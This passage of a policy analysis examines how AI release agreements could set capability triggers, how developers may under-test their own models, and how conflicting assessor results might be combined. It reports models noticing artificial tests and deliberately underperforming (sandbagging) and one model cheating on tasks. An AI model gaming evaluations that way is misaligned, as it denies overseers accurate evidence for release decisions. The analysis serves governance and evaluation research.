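A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. This is a serious problem for a trigger based on loss alone, although Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A loss limit would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 but could have caught the large improvement in 2026.

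Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the figure by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently. Even honest developers' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic also use different test texts. Faisal (2026) noted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A shared limit would require one assessor to run every developer's raw model on the same secret text.

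Finally, a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also pointed out that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. They might then make a sudden leap as soon as the limit was lifted.

Anthropic would rather track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and research speed-up together, and plans to share data with OpenAI and others. That is some progress, but AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the companies disagree about both the unit and the level at which to slow down. The disagreement about the level may be hard to settle with any of these measures. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which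 abilities would appear at which loss, so a loss limit of 0.70 would be partly a guess.

### Tests that wear out and models that notice them

Test scores measure dangerous abilities directly, so they seem to avoid this guesswork, but a test stops being useful once models score too high on it. Suppose the parties agree to withhold any model that solves 80 out of 100 hacking tasks. If ordinary models later solve 95, the parties must either stop every release or write a harder test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

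The parties would also have to decide which score on the new test is equivalent to 80 on the old one. They could run the same models on both tests, but this works badly if recent models get nearly everything right on the old test and older models get nearly everything wrong on the new one. Few models would then be left to connect the two scales.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Developers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a task looks artificial, perhaps because it involves an obviously invented company whose software has a conveniently placed flaw. A model that notices this could behave unusually well or do badly on purpose, and a score below the limit would then be poor evidence that it lacked the ability. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, but a fixed trigger makes this harder because they have to give successive models the same tasks to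 keep scores comparable. If descriptions of those tasks leak, later models may learn them in training.

Compute limits do not have this problem, and loss is much less exposed to it because developers can measure loss before they train the model to pursue goals. This is a good reason to keep such measures in an agreement even if they track danger only loosely.

### Who revises the number

The parties to any lasting agreement will have to revise their trigger, because better training methods weaken a compute limit, reinforcement learning can make loss misleading, and tests become less useful over time. They will then argue about whether the limit is too low instead of whether a model is too dangerous. This is still an improvement if they review the limit on a fixed schedule and not in the week before a launch. But a developer can often predict that its next model will cross the limit, which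 gives it a strong reason to ask for a higher one before it starts training.

The parties should therefore settle in advance what happens if they cannot agree on a revision. If a compute limit stays in force, it becomes less strict every year, which helps whoever wants to release more capable models. If it falls automatically each year, whoever wants stricter rules can get them by refusing to negotiate. The parties could let any one of them lower the limit and require everyone's consent to raise it. This would better protect the public against dangerous models that the limit fails to catch, but it would also let a developer that had fallen behind keep its competitors from releasing anything better.

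## Whether developers test their own models too weakly

Whoever decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, much of the evidence will come from tests that the developer ran on its own model. Even a fixed trigger based on test scores depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to score well, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to put less effort into this.

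### When weak testing pays

Let *G* be what a developer gains by releasing a model that a thorough test would have stopped. Let *q* be the probability that someone later exposes the weak testing, and *P* what exposure would cost the developer in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Weak testing is profitable when *G* > *qP*. In a hypothetical case where *G* is $200 million and *q* is 10%, *P* must exceed $2 billion to deter the developer.

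Few penalties are that large. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, which reaches $2 billion only for a company with turnover of about $67 billion or more. Losing customers' trust might cost more, but a developer can't easily predict how much and may hope that customers will forgive it. Raising *q* is probably easier than raising penalties. If outsiders would expose weak testing half the time, a penalty of just over $400 million would be enough.

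Weak tests also save money and time, even when the model is under the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thorough test would stop the model, and that a weak test saves $5 million. On average the developer gains from weak testing if 0.1 × (*G* − *qP*) + $5 million is positive, so with the same *G* and *q*, *P* must now exceed $2.5 billion to deter it. A developer that is confident of passing has this extra reason to test weakly, and probably won't think of it as cheating.

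A release agreement makes *G* larger. A developer whose model crosses a threshold in its own safety framework can often add safeguards and release it anyway, or argue about what the framework means. Under an agreement, the same finding could block the launch while competitors keep selling their models. If the delay costs $200 million in sales and competitors permanently take customers worth another $300 million, *G* is $500 million and *P* must exceed $5 billion.

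Coordinated pausing would protect the developer from most of the second loss, because its competitors would have to pause too. But that would also leave those competitors little reason to expose the developer's weak testing. An agreement that holds back only the model that failed gives them a strong reason to expose weak testing, which should raise *q*.

### Cheating, haste, lack of skill and sandbagging

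The formula describes a developer that tests weakly on purpose, perhaps by allowing the model too few attempts or by leaving out tools that an attacker would have. A developer in a hurry may do the same things without wanting a low score, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

Sometimes testers don't know how to get the best out of a model. CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024, initially showed OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploiting only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). Meta had no obvious reason to make a competitor's model look harmless, but if OpenAI had published the 5% itself to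 justify a release, many people would have assumed that it had tested the model weakly on purpose.

A model may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR checked GPT-5 for this by using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. METR also found through this review that the model had cheated on many tasks. METR was more confident because OpenAI had answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the results might be misleading, but METR had to trust OpenAI's answers.

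Further training on dangerous tasks can sometimes reveal what a sandbagging model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software vulnerabilities, where people can supply examples. They don't think it can uncover an ability that no human has, because nobody could write the training examples.

Heavier penalties would mainly deter developers from deliberately under-eliciting their models' capabilities and, to some extent, from rushing their tests. They would do little about lack of skill. An agreement that punished only deliberate under-elicitation would also require someone to prove what the developer intended. It would be simpler to set a minimum amount of elicitation effort and hold every developer to it, whatever its reasons for falling short.

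### What outsiders can check

An outside evaluator with the developer's test records can check:

- the prompts, including whether the testers tried several phrasings and used a version of the model that doesn't refuse;
- the tools, such as internet access, software and scaffolding, and whether a real attacker could provide better ones;
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learned after each one if it had succeeded;
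- any further training on similar tasks, which matters most if someone could steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them;
- whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, recommends matching testers' effort to what likely attackers could realistically achieve. It also recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, which often appear soon after a release, and separating the people who assess a model from those who build it.

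Developers don't always show that their testing methods match what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave one framework 50% on this point. The company had listed suitable methods, including further training and tools, but had not shown that they met this standard.

The last check in the list can be fairly exact. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated how much a score would improve if the token budget increased tenfold. It did this by dividing the improvement from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the estimate is about ten percentage points. The study treated anything below one point as a sign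 that the score had nearly levelled off, so a developer that stopped at 50 million tokens in this example would have stopped too early.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because different tools might still raise the score sharply, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation could be better. So although an outsider can prove that a test was too weak by getting a higher score, they can't prove that any test was strong enough.

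Outsiders often can't see enough of a developer's testing to check even the basics. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the test conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Companies' reports have similar gaps. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for saying its models had no dangerous hacking ability without saying what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most companies don't report test results from both before and after adding safeguards, so readers can't tell a weak model from a well-guarded one.

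Publishing every detail of their tests would be unwise for developers, since the best way to draw out a dangerous ability is also useful to an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recognises that such methods could be too sensitive to share. Developers could show them to a few evaluators in confidence, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

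*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that the tests adequately drew out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate, even if the model had passed every test. Developers would then gain much less from testing weakly. The rule would also stop many harmless models if Barnett and Thiergart are right to doubt that anyone can currently justify several of these assumptions.

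### How far scores move

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much difference a larger budget makes. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let them submit many answers to each problem. The average gains varied enormously:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
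| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Letting the models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they didn't. This feedback matters when choosing a realistic test because a novice growing a pathogen, unlike a hacker, may not find out at once whether an attempt has worked.

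These figures may overstate what a user would get in practice, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve problems. But more effort clearly matters for hacking. In separate data, all ten models that attempted AISI's 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* translates this into the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had an 80% chance of completing a two-hour hacking task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and a 14-hour task with 50 million. If an agreement set its withholding threshold at eight hours, these models would cross it only when tested with the larger budget.

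An attacker may not need much skill to benefit from a larger token budget. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in simulated attacks on company networks and industrial control systems, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical expertise. One of these attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

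AISI, which sells no models, has also used the 2.5-million limit. It said that without the limit, models would succeed so often on its existing tasks that it could not calculate how long a task they could handle. To compare models fairly, it accepted that the limit would understate their abilities. A low limit is therefore not evidence of bad faith. It is fine for tracking progress, but a developer should not use the resulting score to clear a model for release.

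Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so even an honest developer that runs the same test on each new model will understate the models' abilities by more each time. An agreement that set a budget in 2026 would have to raise it later or require testers to continue until the score stopped rising.

More spending does not always help, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it improved results unevenly on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On a defensive test in which models investigate an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some lower-scoring rivals. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also warns that standard tests can overstate ability, because they resemble the tasks that developers use in training. It recommends studying a few realistic tasks closely, because testers cannot fix incidental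 problems, such as a broken tool, by hand across hundreds of tasks.

### When outsiders looked again

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it described the model's hacking abilities as comparable to those of earlier models. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) of the security company XBOW agreed, in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, that this was true of the model on its own, but said that GPT-5 doubled the performance of XBOW's hacking agent. XBOW sells that agent, so it had a commercial interest in advertising the result. Doubling the agent's performance also doesn't establish that GPT-5 had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds. Still, a criminal group could build an agent too, and a test of the model on its own would miss what the group could do with it.

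This case suggests that *q* can be high once a model is public, because thousands of people immediately start trying to get more out of it. But this happens only after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, but the dispute was over how to interpret the company's figures, not whether Anthropic had tested a model too weakly.

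Outside evaluators have sometimes found limits in models as well as abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of an OpenAI model without the safeguards planned for its release. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in mobile operating systems and databases, but it struggled with well-defended targets and long chains of reasoning. METR, another outside evaluator, did not find GPT-5 hiding its abilities.

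Developers have also been willing to classify their own models as dangerous. OpenAI voluntarily treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had done with an earlier agent.

These cases are not a fair sample. Outside evaluators get early access only to models that a developer agrees to show them, and a security company that found nothing new in GPT-5 would have been unlikely to write about it. The cases show that developers' tests can miss a lot, but not that any developer weakened a test on purpose.

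### Evidence from factories and banks

Older industries offer better evidence of deliberate misreporting, including from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Certain factories there had to have private auditors measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes what happened when they changed this arrangement.

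The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to using more honest people. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

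The result suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on who controls the auditor's income, and that companies behave better when they expect an honest report. A developer that expected a thorough test might likewise build stronger safeguards beforehand. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment of auditors would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again and get close to the true figure, whereas a second evaluator's score still gives only a minimum for what the model can do.

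Banks are closer to AI developers in that regulators let many of them use their own models to estimate risk. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs its losses. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng tested whether this affects what banks report in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Banks estimate a trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or about 0.6 times a quarter. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimate substantially more often in the following quarter. It had apparently understated its risk when it could least spare the capital that an honest estimate would have required.

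Matthew Plosser and João Santos used a different method in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). They compared the default risks reported by banks that had lent to the same company together, which should be roughly equal. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower risk for the same borrower. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk their models understated. These banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator, which poor modelling alone would not explain.

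The bank studies suggest three checks for AI. Evaluators should be most suspicious when a developer badly needs a launch, for example because it is raising money or losing customers. Several evaluators could also assess the same model separately, as the lenders did with one borrower. Finally, someone could compare what a developer tells evaluators with what it tells customers. A company that allows a hundred attempts per problem when it advertises a model, but only one when it tests for danger, would need to explain the difference.

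The analogy with banks is weaker when it comes to finding mistakes afterwards. A bank learns its trading losses every day, so a regulator can soon see whether the bank underestimated them. A model that could help make a biological weapon might be on sale for years before anyone used it that way, and the absence of an attack would not prove that the developer had tested it properly.

Large penalties alone may not solve the problem either. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The fraud eventually cost the company more than $30 billion. American researchers helped expose it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's managers presumably thought they wouldn't get caught, in which case a realistic test would have deterred them more than a larger fine.

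### Reasons to overstate danger

Developers can also gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is. A warning can advertise the model and support calls for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Critics accused OpenAI of this kind of exaggeration in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

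The temptation to exaggerate a model's danger depends on what the developer would lose by doing so. OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High in biology, which required some safeguards but didn't stop the release. If a release agreement required the company to withhold the model, it would normally lose about as much by exaggerating as it could gain by hiding a real danger. But a company that lacks the computing power to serve a large model to everyone might lose little by announcing that the model is too dangerous to sell.

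A warning that benefits the company may still be true. Anthropic got a great deal of attention by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but the jump in hacking ability it reported was real. Epoch AI checked the claim by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they are weaker evidence of how well it finds them.

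Rivals have a simpler reason to exaggerate, because a false alarm could take a competitor's product off the market. In the invented case above, competitors gained customers worth $300 million while one developer waited. If a single rival expected to win all those customers, it would be worth spending $1 million on a hostile test with even a 1% chance of stopping the launch. The rival could hire expert hackers and spend far more on tokens than any likely attacker. If the threshold concerned novices, the experts' success would be weak evidence that the model had crossed it. An agreement therefore needs to set both a minimum and a maximum for how much help testers give a model, before anyone sees the results.

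A false claim that a model is dangerous is easier to catch than a false claim that it is safe. A rival that says a model can break into a certain kind of system can share its prompts and tools, so others can test whether the attack works. But a developer that says its model can't do this can only show that its own attempts failed.

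## How conflicting test results are turned into one decision

When assessors disagree about whether a model has crossed a withholding threshold, the parties to a release agreement still need to reach one decision before the developer can release it.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given all the evidence. Let *L* be the cost of wrongly releasing it and *C* the cost of wrongly withholding it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pL*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Withholding is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

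*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrong release does twenty times as much harm as a wrong delay, the cut-off for holding a model back is a 1/21 probability, or about 4.8%, that it is over the threshold. This is strict enough that an adjudicator assessing 21 models, each with exactly that probability, would on average hold back 20 harmless models to stop one dangerous one.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the decision. Suppose everyone puts *p* at 10%. A developer that thinks most misuse would fail, and that its customers would lose a lot by waiting, might put *L* at only twice *C*. Its cut-off would then be 33%, so it would release the model. A health official worried about a pandemic might put *L* at a hundred times *C*. The official's cut-off would then be about 1%, so the official would withhold the model. They would agree only if more tests moved *p* above 33%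 or below 1%.

The parties should therefore agree on a cut-off before they disagree about a particular model. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so they don't need to give a pandemic a dollar value. But different decisions need different ratios, because less is lost in a short delay than in a long one. If two more weeks of testing would settle the question, and the loss from waiting were a tenth of *C*, the 4.8% cut-off would fall to about 0.5%. A small doubt about safety can justify a brief pause for testing even if it wouldn't justify keeping the model off the market for a year.

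### Three assessors and three voting rules

Suppose a developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator all test the same model. Each fails to flag 20% of models that are over the threshold and wrongly flags about 10% of those under it, and their errors are independent. The parties could withhold the model if at least one of the three flags it, if a majority do, or only if all three do. The last two columns of the table give the average loss per model if one model in five is over the threshold.

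| Who must object | Misses | False alarms | Average cost if *L* = 20*C* | Average cost if *L* = 5*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single assessor, working alone | 20% | 10% | 0.88*C* | 0.28*C* |
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.25*C* | 0.22*C* |
| A majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.44*C* | 0.13*C* |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 1.95*C* | 0.49*C* |

If any one assessor can withhold the model, the group misses a crossing only when all three do, which has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of happening. But the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. This rule has the lowest expected loss when *L* is twenty times *C*, but a majority vote has a lower one when *L* is only five times *C*.

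The best rule changes because the cut-off moves while the probability implied by a split result stays the same. If one assessor objects and two clear the model, the probability that it is over the threshold is 9%, which is above the 4.8% cut-off but below the 16.7% cut-off that applies when *L* is five times *C*. If two assessors object, the probability is 78%. Waiting for the third to object makes sense only if a wrong delay does about three and a half times as much harm as a wrong release, which hardly anyone believes. Requiring all three objections would also give the developer a veto over findings against its own model.

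Voting also discards information. Suppose each assessor objects only when it thinks the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. Three assessors who all put the probability at 40% would clear the model unanimously, although 40% is far above any of the cut-offs discussed so far. Asking each assessor for a probability would be better. METR's team could probably have given one for Anthropic's research speed-up, even though the team's range of plausible values lay on both sides of the threshold.

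### Shared tests and shared blind spots

A second opinion is valuable only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose three assessors each miss 20% of threshold crossings, and half of each assessor's misses have a common cause, such as a test that leaves out an important skill or weak elicitation that all three copied from the developer. All three then miss the same 10% of crossings. Each independently misses 11.1% of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. The chance that all three miss a crossing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%, compared with 0.8% if all their misses were independent.

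If false alarms are still independent, they remain at 27.1%, so the parties get all the false alarms of the cautious rule but lose most of its benefit. With ten assessors, the group would still miss about 10% of crossings, and false alarms would rise to 65%. A unanimous clearance is also weaker evidence. Three clean results reduce a 20% probability of a crossing to 0.3% if mistakes are independent, but only to 3.4% if half the misses have a common cause.

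Biological testing may already have this problem. OpenAI tests its models on virology questions from SecureBio, and SecureBio separately assesses those models with its Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio is now helping to build the same test into the European Commission's assessments, and it previously had a contract with CAISI. Reassuring scores from a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator could therefore add little to one another as evidence.

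Reviews of a developer's own data are even less independent. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, it used the company's Risk Report, system card and a confidential supplement, as well as its own measurements and impressions of the model. METR's measurements could have revealed a mistake in Anthropic's data, but the rest of the evidence would probably have contained the same mistake.

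The example also assumes that assessors miss every crossing equally often, but a model just over the threshold is the easiest to miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search for the most dangerous thing a model can do. In their mathematical model, tests can understate the danger but never overstate it. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *r*, the chance of missing a crossing is *e*^(−*rd*), where *d* is how far the model is over the threshold.

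If *r* is 0.1 on an invented scale, an assessor would miss 61% of models five points over the threshold but only 14% of those twenty points over. Three assessors with independent tests could add their rates together, and would together miss 22% of the models five points over. If they all ran the same tests in the same way, they could still miss 61%. Having at least one assessor design tests without seeing anyone else's therefore seems worthwhile, even though the results will be harder to compare.

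### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. An agreement can let a developer release its model unless someone shows that it is over the threshold, or forbid release until the developer shows that it is under. If proof means 95% confidence, a critic who bears the burden must show that *p* is above 95%, while a developer that bears it must show that *p* is below 5%. Putting the burden on the developer therefore roughly matches the cost rule when a wrong release is about twenty times as bad as a wrong delay.

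For example, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 but did not find that the model had crossed a threshold. That criticism could have been enough to hold the model back under an agreement that required the developer to show the model was below the threshold, but it would have had no effect under one that required METR to show the model had crossed it.

Developers are usually better placed to carry the burden of proof, since they have the model and the training records and can run more tests. If every unanswered question counted in a developer's favour, the developer would benefit from not investigating.

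Showing that a model lacks an ability is hard. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a substitute task rules out a dangerous ability only if success at that task is necessary for the dangerous one. They think testers might justify this assumption for misuse by people, if the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might find a route that doesn't require the tested skill. A developer that had to rule out every such route might never be able to release an advanced model.

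An agreement could avoid this by shifting the burden of proof as a model gets closer to the threshold. A model clearly weaker than models already on sale would need no special proof. Once a model exceeded an agreed warning score, its developer would have to show that the model was still under the threshold.

### The precautionary determinations of 2025

Anthropic had a rule of roughly this kind in 2025. The company explained that a model needed stronger protections if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

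Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and that some outside testers reported it performed unlike any model they had examined. The company noted that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, while it continued to investigate whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model did not. Anthropic later explained that it had concentrated on biological weapons because of the potential consequences, which is a judgement about the size of the harm (*L*) rather than its probability (*p*).

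OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code. The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was mixed:

- The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert on a test about laboratory protocols.
- SecureBio found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on many tasks. But it answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.
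- Seven outside experts saw substantial potential to help users, particularly graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the High threshold for biology, but gave it that rating anyway. It reasoned that several improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High the following month, although SecureBio had found it broadly similar to o3. This time OpenAI said it mainly wanted to be ready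 for more capable updates.

In all three cases, the companies gave up relatively little by being cautious because they could still release their models. Suppose that *L* is 20*C*, and that safeguards cost 0.1*C* and prevent 80% of the harm. Releasing the model with safeguards then has an expected cost of 0.1*C* + 4*pC*. This is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.6% and 18%. If *p* is 10%, the developer should add the safeguards and release the model, but an agreement that allowed only unrestricted release or none would make it withhold the model.

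The calculation depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only 40% of the harm, withholding would become the better choice at about 7%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a large gap in Anthropic's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges.

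A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference matters little in practice when a company applies the same safeguards to both. It could matter much more in a release agreement if a developer had to inform its rivals or submit to a joint test only when a model was confirmed to have crossed the threshold. The parties could avoid this by giving a precautionary determination the same consequences as a confirmed one until someone lifts it.

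### How the companies treated later models

Both companies were still using these safeguards in 2026. In July, Anthropic applied the same ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 5 as to Opus 4.8. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant High in both biology and cybersecurity, a first for its Instant models. Anthropic's language also became firmer. When it released Opus 4, it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, but it later judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

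Anthropic resolved its doubts differently for a higher threshold, which concerns help with *novel* chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the generally available version. Anthropic may have been more confident than it was about Opus 4, but these statements would not be enough if a developer had to prove that its model was under the threshold.

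The change fits Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on overall risk. This gives Anthropic room to weigh evidence sensibly but makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much doubt would stop a release.

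OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a better model for an agreement, because the company acted before it had a firm finding. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more testing, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime. It then released Astra with safeguards that it had itself judged sufficient, a decision that an agreement might give to someone else.

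### Weighting assessors by access and track record

An assessor with good access to a model should count for more than one without it, but how much more should depend on whether the assessor finds the model over or under the threshold. For example, a well-equipped assessor might miss 5% of crossings, while one that has had two days with a restricted version of the model misses 60%. Both raise false alarms 10% of the time, and before they start, the model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold.

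| | Probability of a crossing after a clearance | Probability of a crossing after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped assessor | 1.4% | 70% |
| Poorly equipped assessor | 14% | 50% |

When an assessor has poor access to a model, its report that the model is safe provides almost no evidence of safety, but its report of a danger is still strong evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to give everything the assessor reports the same low weight.

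During two of SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, for example, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after one short reasoning step, and its scores fell below o3's. Those scores were poor evidence that the agent was harmless, and an adjudicator who knew about the change could have set them aside.

Weighting assessors by track record is attractive but difficult. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no established record of predicting what future models could do. A useful record of misses would also take a long time to build. An assessor that misses 20% of threshold crossings has about a 38% chance of missing no more than one out of ten, and one miss is what people would expect from an assessor with half that miss rate.

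The record would also be lopsided, because the public may learn after release that a cleared model is dangerous, but outsiders may never get to test a harmless model that a false alarm kept off the market. An assessor that objects to everything could therefore look very good. The parties could instead give assessors a mix of models, some with an ability that researchers had hidden in them and some without it. This would reveal both missed dangers and false alarms in months, though an assessor that is good at finding planted abilities might be worse at finding natural ones.

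### When assessors measured different things

Test results that seem to conflict may measure different things. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

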